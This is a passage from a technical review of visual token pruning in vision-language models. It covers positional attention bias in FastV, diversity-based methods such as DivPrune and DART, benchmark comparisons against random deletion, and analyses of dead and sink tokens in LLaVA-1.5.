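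Window FastV keeps the same number of tokens in every window, whether it shows a street sign or empty sky. With 144 tokens, the TextVQA score fell from 53.6 to 50.8, presumably because the method could no longer concentrate its tokens on the writing. With 77.8% of the tokens deleted, grounding performance rose only from 18.8% to 20.2% of the full model's. Random selection did slightly better than Window FastV in all three comparisons. The windows help mainly by spreading the tokens out, and there is little sign that attention picks good tokens within them.

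Zhao and colleagues instead treat the attention $a_i$ that visual token i receives as the product of a positional factor and a part that depends on content. They estimate the positional factor with the exponential curve described above and divide by it:

$$\hat a_i = \frac{a_i}{f(i/L)}, \qquad f(x) = \mu\, e^{\sigma x}$$

where L is the number of visual tokens, and μ and σ are fitted to attention scores from many images. With the VQAv2 curve, a patch at the very end of the sequence needs about 2.5 times as much raw attention as one at the start to reach the same rank.

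Their second correction concerns padding. LLaVA-1.5 takes square images, so it fills out other shapes with blank strips. Zhao and colleagues found that the tokens for these strips act as attention sinks, so they set the scores of padding tokens to zero. With 128 of 576 tokens kept, the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

| Ranking used by FastV | POPE | MMBench | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
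| Original attention | 72.0 | 63.7 | 59.6 |
| Attention without RoPE | 73.9 | 59.6 | 58.4 |
| Divided by the average attention at each position | 76.7 | 62.9 | 59.8 |
| Divided by the fitted curve | 77.6 | 63.8 | 61.7 |
| Divided by the fitted curve, padding set to zero | 83.1 | 63.9 | 62.5 |
| No pruning | 85.9 | 64.3 | 63.1 |

Padding accounts for much of the problem. On three of the tests, the curve alone raised FastV's average from 62.0 to 64.0, removing padding alone raised it to 64.2, and doing both raised it to 64.6. The gains overlap, probably because padding a landscape photograph leaves a blank strip along the bottom edge, where both flaws raise the ranking of the same useless tokens. Padding cannot be the whole explanation, because FastV also favours the lower part of square images, which need no padding.

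Changing what the strips contain helped little. Filling them with a constant colour or random values left the average between 62.0 and 62.2. Filling them with a mirror image of the photograph moved the sinks to background patches inside the photograph and gave an average of 62.3.

The correction matters less in later layers, as expected given that the bias fades with depth. On TextVQA, it added 1.3 points when FastV pruned after layer 1 and 0.1 after layer 16. It also added only 0.4 points to SparseVLM's average over the ten tests. FastV's baseline score differs between papers by more than the correction changes it. In conference slides for *Beyond Text-Visual Attention*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report an average of 52.9 for FastV on the same ten tests with the same number of tokens, while Zhao and colleagues report 59.6.

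*D2Pruner*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), also divides by a positional factor but measures it directly instead of fitting a curve:

$$A_{\text{rel}} = \frac{A_{\text{ori}}}{A_{\text{bias}} + \epsilon}$$

Here $A_{\text{ori}}$ is the attention from the last text token to each patch for the current question, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. $A_{\text{bias}}$ is meant to be the attention each position receives when there is no meaningful visual content. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimate it by asking the model to describe 1,000 photographs and averaging the attention at each position. Averaging smooths out the differences between the photographs but keeps whatever they have in common. If photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, dividing by $A_{\text{bias}}$ will penalise the middle patches for a reason unrelated to position codes. A blank image would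 avoid this problem, though the model might respond to it in unusual ways.

With 60% of the visual tokens deleted, LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 85.9% of its grounding performance with D2Pruner and 70.8% with FastV. D2Pruner also selects tokens for diversity, so the correction for positional bias does not explain the whole difference, but the correction alone still beat FastV. This conflicts somewhat with Zhao and colleagues' finding that dividing by a plain average barely helps. They attribute the small benefit to noise in the average, and the two groups also used different tasks.

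### A property of RoPE or a habit learned from text

Endo and colleagues, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, and Pathak and Han all attribute the bias to RoPE's decay with distance. *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) describes the bias as built into the model's mechanism, not learned in training. Zhao and colleagues disagree, arguing that language models learn to favour recent tokens by training to predict the next word in sequential text, so changing the position codes cannot fully remove the bias. Their main evidence is that scoring without RoPE did not reliably help.

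An experiment in *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that position numbers affect attention directly. After LLaVA-1.5-7B was pruned to 64 visual tokens, the tokens either kept their original, widely spaced numbers or were renumbered consecutively, which brought most of them closer to the text. Renumbering increased the text's attention to the visual tokens. It also improved the model's performance on TextVQA but worsened it on RefCOCO, where the original numbers presumably help the model place the box.

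This result fits both explanations, because a model that has learned to favour recent tokens can only do so using its information about position. In the score formula, the turning speeds $g_m$ are fixed by design, while training determines the lengths and initial angles of the arrows. RoPE makes it easy for a model to favour nearby tokens, and training on text encourages this.

RoPE is probably not the only cause of the bias. Barbero and colleagues' result for random queries and keys implies that, before training shapes these vectors, RoPE does not favour nearby tokens on average. RoPE also applies the same rotation in every layer of a model like LLaVA-1.5, yet the bias is strong in the first layers and fades later. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) offers one reason for the fading. It finds that RoPE's decay is small and that, over several layers, the causal mask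 counters it by favouring early tokens. Learned differences between the layers may also contribute.

Pathak and Han's own remedy keeps RoPE but relaxes the causal mask, so that early patches can attend to important later ones. Their method kept 99.02% of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's performance with about a fifth of the computation. But it also merges similar tokens, so this result is only weak evidence about the cause of the bias.

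A model's attention can favor some image positions without its answers being more accurate there. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond the Vision Encoder* by placing a photograph among eight others in a three-by-three grid and asking whether any of the nine matched a caption. They repeated this for 10,000 photographs, moving each one through all nine positions. A version of LLaVA-NeXT was right about 75% of the time when the matching photograph was in the top row and 69% when it was in the bottom row, although the bottom row is nearest the text. Across the models they tested, accuracy did not follow the photograph's distance from the text, and changing the number of visual tokens barely changed the pattern. They attribute the pattern to the mismatch between the encoder's two-way attention and the language model's causal mask. A model can evidently use patches that receive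 little attention when it keeps all its tokens, but FastV deletes those patches.

### Models with two-dimensional positions

Qwen2-VL and its successors give each visual token three position numbers, for time, height and width, and assign some of the dimension pairs that RoPE rotates to each. *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding* (2025) explains that the time number is constant within a single image. The other two numbers give the patch's row and column. The text after the image continues from the largest number used. In a picture of 24 by 24 tokens, the top row is therefore only 23 steps further from the question than the bottom row, instead of the 552 steps that numbering the tokens row by row would give. Any decay in attention with distance should be much weaker, though it would still favour the bottom and the right of the image.

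*Circle-RoPE* (2025) removes the difference by placing all the image tokens at the same distance from every text token. Giving every image token the same position number would also do this, but the language model could then no longer use the numbers to tell where each token sits in the picture. Losing that information may matter less than it seems for some models, because the image encoder has already recorded where things are. When *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) removed the horizontal position codes from the encoder of a small Qwen2.5-VL model, 99.2% of the model's answers to left-right questions became "left".

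Even with two-dimensional positions, a model's accuracy still depends somewhat on where the image is. In Zhu and colleagues' grid test, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was the most consistent model, with accuracy between 80.0% and 84.2% depending on the photograph's position. The newer Qwen3-VL-8B, which interleaves the arrows for the three directions instead of grouping them, varied more, from 68.0% to 76.2%. LLaVA's accuracy ranged from 65.9% to 77.8%.

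Attention in these models is also biased, but in a different direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues averaged attention over their 1,000 photographs and found that LLaVA attends more to the bottom of the image, while Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL attend more to the edges. *HIPPO* (2026) reports a similar bias in a 72-billion-parameter video model. Tokens near the top and bottom edges made up about 20% of each frame but between 44% and 57.8% of the tokens with the highest attention.

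Distance from the text cannot explain a preference for the top edge. Zhang, Yu and colleagues attribute the contrast to LLaVA using absolute position encodings while the other two models use relative ones, such as RoPE. However, LLaVA's language model also uses RoPE. Attention sinks are another possible cause, since they tend to form on background patches, which are common near the edges of photographs.

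Some of the repairs therefore do not work on newer models. An exponential curve can only rise or fall along the sequence, so it cannot describe a preference for both the top and the bottom of the image. A measured map like D2Pruner's can, because it can have any shape. With 90% of its visual tokens deleted, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 81.7% of its average performance on seven tests using D2Pruner, compared with 67.1% using FastV.

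## Random, uniform and diversity-based selection

Random deletion beat not only Window FastV but also FastV itself when Wen and colleagues tested several ways of reducing LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens. Average performance on eight tests, relative to the full model, was:

| How the tokens are reduced | 144 tokens left | 64 tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling (averaging neighbouring tokens) | 96.4% | 87.6% |
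| Random deletion | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| SparseVLM | 93.5% | 87.3% |
| FastV | 89.8% | 78.2% |
| FastV reversed (lowest-scored tokens kept) | 70.8% | 61.8% |

At 144 tokens, FastV trails random deletion by about 5 points, partly because it scored 42.1 on the Chinese version of MMBench, where random deletion scored 54.1. Without that test, the gap is about 3 points. FastV scored higher on TextVQA, 53.6 to 51.7.

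Keeping the tokens that FastV ranks lowest was far worse than deleting tokens at random, so the scores contain some information about which tokens matter. But the highest-scoring tokens are concentrated in the lower part of the image, and the loss of coverage from keeping only those seems to outweigh the benefit of choosing better tokens. Poor coverage probably also explains part of the bad result from keeping the lowest-ranked tokens, which tend to lie near the top.

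### Why a random quarter is often enough

Suppose that any one of m visual tokens is enough to answer a question, and that random deletion keeps each token with probability q. The model loses the answer only if all m tokens disappear, so the answer survives with probability of about

$$P = 1 - (1-q)^m$$

| Tokens that would each suffice (m) | A quarter kept | A ninth kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 11% |
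| 3 | 58% | 30% |
| 10 | 94% | 69% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 97% |

A car that covers ten patches will therefore usually have some of them left after 75% of the tokens are deleted. A method that keeps one solid quarter of the image also keeps 2.5 of the ten patches on average. But because the patches are adjacent, it tends to keep all or none of them, so some of the car remains only about a quarter of the time.

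Random deletion does badly when the answer depends on several particular tokens. If a house number covers three patches, the model needs all three, and each has a 25% chance of being kept, the chance of keeping them all is 0.25³, or 1.6%. Real tokens usually carry some of the needed information rather than all or none of it, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it explains how random deletion can leave accuracy intact on some questions and sharply reduce it on others.

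The success of random deletion is good evidence that, for most questions in these tests, the useful information is available from many different tokens. The deleted tokens may still have contained useful information that other tokens also contained. That information may also have been concentrated in one part of the photograph, because the encoder mixed information across patches before the deletion. Deep in the language model, random deletion may instead be harmless because the model no longer needs the visual tokens.

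Relative scores also make the losses look small. On POPE, where every question has a yes-or-no answer, random deletion to 144 tokens lowered the score from 85.9 to 79.4, which is 92% of the full model's score. If guessing scores about 50, the model lost 18% of what the image had added to its score.

Many test questions also need only a coarse view of the picture. *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* (2025) tested another uniform method, shrinking the image before encoding it. With Qwen2-VL-7B, this beat more sophisticated ways of reducing tokens on general tests but did worse than them on charts.

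### Choosing tokens that differ from one another

A random selection can waste several tokens on the same patch of sky and miss the only patch that shows a dog. Diversity-based methods try to prevent this by comparing the tokens with each other. Alvar, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *DivPrune*, look for the set S of n tokens whose two most similar members are as far apart as possible:

$$\max_{|S|=n}\; \min_{i \neq j \in S} d(i,j), \qquad d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{v_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert v_i\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert}$$

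where $v_i$ is the vector of token i and d is the cosine distance, which is zero for vectors that point the same way. DivPrune selects the tokens before the language model starts:

1. Compute the distance between every pair of visual tokens.
2. Start with the token whose nearest neighbour is furthest away.
3. For each remaining token, find the distance to the nearest token already selected, and add the token for which this distance is largest.
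4. Repeat step 3 until n tokens are selected, and delete the rest.

Alvar and colleagues call this an exact solution, but the procedure is greedy and can miss the best set. For example, suppose two tokens are to be kept from five whose vectors point at 0, 10, 50, 90 and 100 degrees. The procedure first selects the token at 50 degrees, because it is farthest from its nearest neighbour, and then adds the one at 0 or 100. The best pair is 0 and 100, which are twice as far apart. The difference may matter less when dozens of tokens are kept.

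A larger weakness is that distance measures how unusual a token is rather than how useful it is. For example, a stray reflection can rank above a second patch of the face that the question is about.

Diversity-based selection may also use a poor measure of distance. According to *Centering before Pruning* (2026), visual tokens share a common direction that hides the differences between them. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98 and look like duplicates. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. The paper proposes subtracting the mean of the tokens before selecting among them.

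*Stop Looking for "Important Tokens" in Multimodal Language Models* (Wen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DART, which needs about 4,500 comparisons for 576 visual tokens, whereas DivPrune needs 165,600. After layer 2 of the language model, DART picks a few reference tokens called pivots (eight in the main experiments) and measures the cosine similarity of every other visual token to them. It keeps the pivots and the tokens least similar to them. But it never compares the other retained tokens with one another, so it can keep two nearly identical patches if neither resembles a pivot.

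On ten tests with LLaVA-1.5-7B, DART kept 98.8% of the full model's performance with 192 tokens and 93.7% with 64, while FastV kept 91.2% and 77.3%. The choice of pivot tokens made little difference. Random pivots did only 1.2% worse than the best choice, and pivots with the highest attention scores did just 0.2% better than those with the lowest.

Two rules for choosing pivots also retained sets of tokens that overlapped by less than half on average, yet both sets worked well. Wen and colleagues conclude that there is no single critical set of tokens, as the calculation above would predict. However, two random selections of a ninth of the tokens would overlap by only about 11%, so an overlap of just under half is still compatible with a smaller core of tokens that both rules retain.

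Wen and colleagues also give a theoretical guarantee. If a deleted token has a similarity of more than ε to some pivot, and no token vector is longer than B, then deletion changes the model's output by at most

$$K\,B\sqrt{2(1-\epsilon)}$$

where K is a constant that limits how sharply the output can respond to changes in the set of tokens. The bound is reassuring for near-duplicates. At ε = 0.5, though, it allows a deleted token to be as far from the pivot as the longest vector is long, and nobody knows K for a real model.

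### Attention inside the image encoder

Attention can still be useful if it comes from the image encoder instead of the language model. CLIP's class token concentrates its attention on far fewer patches. VisPruner, the method that Zhang, Cheng and colleagues propose, combines this attention with a check for duplicates:

1. Average the class token's attention over the encoder's heads.
2. Fill a fixed share of the budget with the patches that receive the most attention.
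3. Among the remaining patches, repeatedly remove those most similar to others until the rest fit the budget.
4. Put the selected tokens back in their original order and pass them to the language model.

Step 3 checks for duplicates because the encoder's attention favours foreground objects, while a question may be about the background. In their conference slides, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues compare random selection, attention alone and the full method. On TextVQA, which tests reading, the scores were 48.5, 53.5 and 55.8, so most of the gain came from attention. On POPE, which tests whether a model recognizes which objects are present, they were 75.3, 76.8 and 80.4, so most of the gain came from diversity.

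*VisionZip* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also starts with the tokens that receive the most attention in the encoder, but it then merges the remaining tokens by similarity instead of deleting duplicates. According to the slides, with 64 tokens VisionZip keeps 95.6% of full performance on ten tests and VisPruner keeps 96.6%.

Unlike FastV, these methods select tokens before the language model runs, so every layer processes the shorter sequence and can use fast implementations of attention.

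Baek, Song and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePruner*, examined when attention or diversity is the better criterion. They measured the variety of a set of tokens by its effective rank:

$$\mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

The singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far the tokens extend in each independent direction. The effective rank is 1 if all tokens point the same way and 20 if they fill 20 directions equally. When selecting 64 tokens on POPE, DivPrune had an average effective rank of 21.8, compared with 14.4 for VisPruner and 14.0 for VisionZip. VisPruner's duplicate check therefore produces only slightly more variety than VisionZip's merging.

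They then compared the two criteria on images with different effective ranks before pruning, again with 64 tokens kept. The first, second, fourth and fifth rows are parts of MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning:

| Test | Effective rank of the image | Selected by attention | Selected by diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical calculation | 58 | 55 | 40 |
| Reading | 78 | 140 | 130 |
| ScienceQA | 74 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
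| Counting | 102 | 120 | 140 |
| Recognizing scenes | 103 | 157 | 168 |
| POPE | 106 | 77.4 | 86.0 |

Attention-based selection did better on simple images, where a few objects stand out against a plain background, and diversity-based selection did better on cluttered ones. The table alone is not enough to conclude that image complexity caused this difference, because several parts of MME contain only a few dozen questions and the simple images come with different kinds of questions than the cluttered ones.

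A second experiment provides better evidence because it changes the mixture for each image. When Baek and colleagues made VisPruner select more tokens by attention on simple images and more by diversity on complex ones, its average on four tests rose from 92.8% to 93.8% of full performance. The opposite rule lowered it to 91.8%. Complexity seems to matter, but adjusting the mixture for each image added only about one percentage point.

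Selecting tokens for diversity also led to more captions that mentioned absent objects. With 64 tokens from DivPrune, 57.4% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions mentioned an object that was not in the picture, compared with 51.0% for the full model and 45.4% with FasterVLM, which selects tokens using only encoder attention. However, FasterVLM's captions named 69.3% of the objects present, compared with 76.4% for DivPrune. Scattered tokens may hint at many objects but include too few patches of each for the model to identify them reliably.

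### Random deletion against ten methods

Published comparisons often use different tests, prompts and software. *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?* (Peng, Du and colleagues, 2025) introduces UniPruneBench to compare methods under the same conditions. The benchmark covers ten methods, ten datasets and five models from three families (LLaVA-1.5, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL). Every method that works inside the language model prunes after layer 2. The benchmark tests random deletion both before the language model and inside it.

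On LLaVA-1.5-7B, six of the eight methods compared did worse than random deletion when two thirds or 78% of the tokens were removed. The average scores for two newer models were:

| Method | Where it prunes | InternVL3-8B, 67% deleted | InternVL3-8B, 89% deleted | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 67% deleted | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 89% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivPrune | Before | 69.5 | 64.0 | 59.8 | 52.9 |
| G-Prune | Before | 70.4 | 63.3 | 57.2 | 44.8 |
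| DART | Inside | – | – | 57.8 | 51.0 |
| Random | Before | 64.7 | 60.7 | 57.5 | 50.1 |
| Random | Inside | 67.1 | 60.7 | 56.6 | 49.2 |
| FastV | Inside | 66.2 | 62.3 | 56.5 | 44.0 |
| FitPrune | Inside | 56.7 | 52.2 | 48.4 | 39.7 |
| No pruning | – | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 69.3 |

G-Prune passes importance scores between tokens to find the most representative ones, and FitPrune tries to preserve the original pattern of attention. In Peng and colleagues' results, G-Prune outscores DivPrune on InternVL3-8B with 67% of visual tokens deleted, although they write that DivPrune is the best method for both models at all ratios. G-Prune also scores above the unpruned model in that setting, mostly because of a higher result on instruction following.

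DivPrune is the most consistent method, but on Qwen2.5-VL-7B it beats random deletion by only two or three points. Deleting 89% of the tokens lowers that model's score by more than 16 points even with DivPrune. How many tokens a method removes therefore matters much more than which ones, at least among the better methods.

Combining two methods did not help much either. On InternVL3-8B, deleting two thirds of the tokens with DivPrune and then two thirds of the rest with FastV leaves 11% of the tokens. This combination scored 62.4, while DivPrune alone scored 64.0 with the same share left.

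The ranking changes with the set of tests. *Script* (2025) also uses InternVL3-8B with 80% of the tokens deleted, but includes more tests that involve reading. On those tests, FastV kept 92.6% of the full model's performance and DivPrune kept 82.8%. DivPrune does not use the question to select tokens, so it may delete the patches that contain the relevant words if they are no more distinctive than the rest of the page.

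### When the question's text helps

A person looking for a brand name on a calculator would look at the label first. A model's attention may or may not point to the relevant part of an image in the same way, depending on the task and the layer.

Wen and colleagues tested this with Visual Haystacks, a task where the model must find the photograph that contains one named object and say whether it also contains another. They compared FastV with a version that scores tokens by the attention from the last visual token, which comes before the question and so cannot depend on it. With three photographs and 78% of the tokens deleted, FastV scored 58.3%, the version that ignores the question 55.8% and random deletion 55.6%. The full model scored 66.2%, and guessing would give about 50%. FastV scored highest of the three pruning methods, as expected, but each figure has an error margin of about 1.5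 points, and with two photographs random deletion scored a point higher than FastV.

SparseVLM, which scores visual tokens using selected words from the question, provides stronger evidence for using text to choose which tokens to keep. When the model received only the relevant photograph, it scored 81.3% with SparseVLM, 76.3% with FastV and 75.2% with random deletion.

Using the instruction text to choose which visual tokens to keep can lower scores on general tests. In *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) modified PyramidDrop, which ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive from the last instruction token. They ranked the tokens by the attention between visual tokens instead, keeping the layers and pruning ratios the same. The ranking without text scored higher on GQA, POPE and two versions of MMBench with 192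 tokens left, and its lead generally grew with 128 and 64.

Besides the last text token's positional bias, they give two reasons. In the deeper layers, this token has mixed with visual information and no longer represents the question cleanly. Text also contains little information about where things are, so it is a poor guide to patches that matter for their position.

This result conflicts with the experiments on SparseVLM, where excluding attention between visual tokens improved the POPE score considerably. This may be because the two methods prune at different layers, and the quality of text attention changes substantially with depth.

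Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Matters*, measured that change directly. They took 300 images from each of four question-answering tests, with two questions per image, and divided every image into eight regions. Hiding one region at a time from the language model, they recorded how much less likely the correct answer became. This gives each region r an importance for the question:

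$$h_r = \mathcal{L}(\text{region } r \text{ hidden}) - \mathcal{L}(\text{nothing hidden})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-probability of the correct answer. They then checked, layer by layer, whether the text's attention ranked the regions in the same order. As a control, they exchanged the attention maps of the two questions about the same image. If attention merely followed whatever stands out in the picture, the exchange would make no difference.

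In the early layers, the agreement was weak and the exchange had little effect. Both the agreement and the effect were much stronger at intermediate depths. FastV therefore uses the text's attention at a depth where it contains little information about the question.

Their own method first prunes by attention in the image encoder but keeps some extra candidates, then makes the final selection only halfway through the language model, using attention from the text. In tests on three recent models, with 80% of the tokens deleted and total processing held equal, selecting at the halfway point kept 92.8% of full performance, compared with 84.9% when selecting a quarter of the way through and 90.7% at three quarters.

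With 90% of the tokens deleted, the method kept 90.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's performance on eight tests, while FastV, SparseVLM, VisPruner and two newer methods all kept less than 70%. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because its extra candidates mean it processes 28% of the tokens in the first half of the model and 10% in the second, an average of 19%, while VisPruner processes 10% throughout. It still processed the prompt faster than VisPruner, in 108 milliseconds rather than 124.

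Kang, Park and colleagues also ran a control with the same extra candidates, but used the encoder's attention for the final selection too. Selecting by the text's attention worked substantially better, so the gain does not come only from keeping more tokens for longer. Several of their tests use questions about writing, charts and infographics, where the answer often lies in a few patches that a random selection is likely to miss.

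## What the removable tokens contain

A vision-language model can answer many questions from a random quarter of its visual tokens. The deleted tokens may repeat what other tokens contain, or they may contain nothing about the image. LLaVA-1.5 has both kinds. About 30% of its visual tokens are nearly the same vector whatever the image shows, and the model performs no worse without them. But pruning methods often delete two or three times as many tokens with modest losses, so many of the removable tokens must describe the image.

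### High-norm patches in image encoders

Some tokens lose information about their own patch inside the image encoder. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) measured the norm (vector length) of each token in DINOv2, a Meta encoder trained on images without labels. Most norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.4% of tokens had norms above 150. These tokens came from patches that closely resembled their neighbours, often plain background. They appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

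To find out what the tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models to recover different facts from a single token:

| What the linear model had to recover | Ordinary token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels (error, lower is better) | 18.4 | 25.2 |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% |
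| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% |

A high-norm token therefore contains little information about its own patch but a lot about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues propose that large networks learn to recognise patches that add little and reuse their tokens to store global information. When they tested this by adding a few extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input during training, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. On one dataset, registers raised the score of a method for finding objects without labels from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2, but lowered it from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP, an encoder that learns from captions.

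*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the high norms to a small set of neurons and adds registers to trained models without retraining them. Most encoders discard their registers at the end, but *VGGT-Ω* (2026), a successor to the 3D reconstruction model VGGT, uses them to pass information between photographs.

Even if a patch of blank wall is redundant in the image, its token may therefore hold a summary of the whole scene, and deleting the token would remove that summary.

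### Sinks that form in the language model

The language model produces high-attention tokens of its own. Kang and colleagues recognise these visual attention sinks by their two unusually large entries, which in LLaVA-1.5-7B are numbers 1,415 and 2,533 out of D = 4,096. Their test for a token's vector x is:

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \{1415,\,2533\}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D} x_j^2}}$$

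A token is a sink if φ is at least 20, meaning that one of the two entries is at least 20 times the root-mean-square size of all entries. Hiding the sinks from the text did not lower the model's scores considerably, but hiding the same number of random visual tokens did.

Sinks lie in the background slightly more often than visual tokens do overall. On one set of photographs, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all visual tokens. On another set, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

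Only some of the attention that sinks absorb can be redirected without hurting the model's performance. In the attention heads that focus on the image, Kang and colleagues moved 60% of it to other visual tokens, and the score on GQA rose from 62.0 to 63.5. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer answer.

### Dead, sink and alive tokens

Fan, Tong and colleagues, in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, sorted all of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens into kinds. Their tool, EmbedLens, takes a visual token's vector h as it leaves the projector and looks for the most similar entries in the language model's own vocabulary:

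$$\mathrm{EmbedLens}_k(h) = \operatorname{top}_k \; \frac{h \cdot e_i}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert e_i\rVert}$$

where $e_i$ is the vector that the language model uses for word piece i. If the token for a patch of a bus is close to "bus" and "yellow", its content is readable before the language model has done any work.

They combined this with a search for clusters, using 10,000 photographs. Within each image, they grouped the tokens whose cosine similarity to a chosen token was at least 0.9. The largest group held more tokens than all the others together, and its average vector was nearly the same in every photograph, with a similarity above 0.98. EmbedLens matched these tokens only to punctuation and fragments of words. The full classification is:

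| Kind | Criterion | Share of visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | In the largest cluster, at a similarity of 0.9 | About 30% |
| Encoder sink | Norm above 75 in CLIP's last layer | About 10%, together with language-model sinks |
| Language-model sink | φ of at least 20 | (included above) |
| Alive | All others | About 60% |

Fan and colleagues then deleted each kind before the language model and compared the results with random deletion from the remaining tokens:

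| Tokens deleted | General questions | Reading | Grounding | Hallucination tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 |
| All sinks | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 |
| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 |
| As many others, at random | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 |

Removing the dead tokens did not hurt the model's performance, and it improved object localization by almost four points. In the last row, removing more than 40% of the tokens that are not dead lowers the score on general questions by only 1.5 points. For such questions, the tokens with real content also duplicate one another a good deal, though less so for reading and grounding.

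The dead tokens are weak evidence that images are redundant. They form late in CLIP, from about layer 21, and are the same for every photograph, so they cannot distinguish one photograph from another. The same clusters appear in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has the same encoder, but not in Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL. Many pruning results come from LLaVA-1.5, so part of the surplus in those results may be specific to its encoder.

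### A dispute about encoder sinks

Fan and colleagues conclude that encoder sinks are also empty, because removing them does no harm and their average vector is nearly the same across 1,000 photographs (similarity above 0.99). Darcet and colleagues found otherwise in DINOv2, and *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) disputes the conclusion for LLaVA itself.

Researchers passed visual tokens through the language model while blocking the exchange of information between them, so that each token's output depended only on its own vector. For 300 photographs of cats, the attention sinks were much more strongly associated with the word "cat" than the other tokens were. The researchers also ran the model on 600 questions with either only the sinks or only the other tokens. With only the sinks, the model did well on simple images, but it answered questions about details in busy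 images better with only the other tokens.

Vectors with a similarity of 0.99 can still carry image content, because a large component that they all share can hide smaller differences between them, as it does for visual tokens in general. Encoder sinks do seem to have such a component. Luo and colleagues found that the same three entries are large regardless of the image, and that these are not the entries that are large in the language model's sinks. Even if removing the sinks does no harm, they may not be empty, because the model may be able to assemble the same summary from other tokens.

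The two groups also use different cut-offs. Fan and colleagues use a norm of 75, taken from *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, while Luo and colleagues use 100, which leaves only three to five sinks per image. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the top 2% in each model. A lower cut-off may mix tokens that summarise the image with tokens that don't.

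### Protecting tokens by kind

If dead tokens and sinks are useless, a pruning method should do better the more of them it deletes. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B with FastV and two methods that select tokens by dissimilarity, DART and DivPrune. They ran ten benchmarks at five budgets, keeping between 12.5% and 87.5% of the tokens.

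DivPrune deleted the most non-alive tokens. FastV and DART tended to keep the sinks, because FastV favours tokens with high attention and DART chooses its reference tokens by the length of their key vectors. These tendencies held on every benchmark but did not predict the scores. With half the tokens kept, DivPrune scored higher than FastV on POPE (83.9 to 82.1) and lower on MMBench (74.2 to 75.8).

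Kim and colleagues next exempted one kind of token at a time from deletion, at a budget of 50%, so that each method had to delete other tokens instead. They first had to improve the sorting. Identifying a token's kind by its nearest word piece had misfiled many language-model sinks as alive, so they compared each token with the average vector of each kind as well. The average change over the ten benchmarks was:

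| Protected kind | FastV | DART | DivPrune |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | +1.14% | +1.26% | +1.25% |
| Dead | +0.09% | −0.10% | +0.93% |
| Encoder sinks | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.21% |

Protecting alive tokens helped all three methods, as expected, but the comparison may overstate the benefit. If 60% of the tokens are alive, protecting all of them leaves only 40% to delete, so either the protected versions still deleted some alive tokens or they kept more than half of the image.

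The changes for dead tokens under FastV and DART are too small to be meaningful. MMBench scores in this study move in steps of 0.76 points, which suggests a shortened test of about 132 questions. One extra correct answer on that test accounts for FastV's entire 0.09% gain.

DivPrune's gain of 0.93% is harder to dismiss. If 30% of the 576 tokens are dead, protecting them fills 173 of the 288 available places and leaves 115 for the other 403 tokens. With so few informative tokens, the model would probably do clearly worse unless the dead tokens help in some way or the alive ones overlap so much that 115 places are nearly enough for these benchmarks.

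### Low attention scores that add up

Kim and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attention between kinds of token. Their pairwise score, Pair(r,s), is the average attention between one token of kind r and one of kind s. Their group score, Mass(r,s), adds up the attention between one token of kind r and all tokens of kind s, so that for two different kinds

$$\mathrm{Mass}(r,s) = |s| \cdot \mathrm{Pair}(r,s)$$

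where |s| is the number of tokens of kind s. Dead tokens have low pairwise scores, but there are so many of them that their group score is comparable to that of the alive tokens.

In Luo and colleagues' measurements, an encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention from the answer and an ordinary visual token received 0.15%. Because there were many more ordinary tokens, 570 of them together received about 87%, while four sinks received about 4.5%. Ranking tokens by their individual scores, as FastV does, does not account for these totals.

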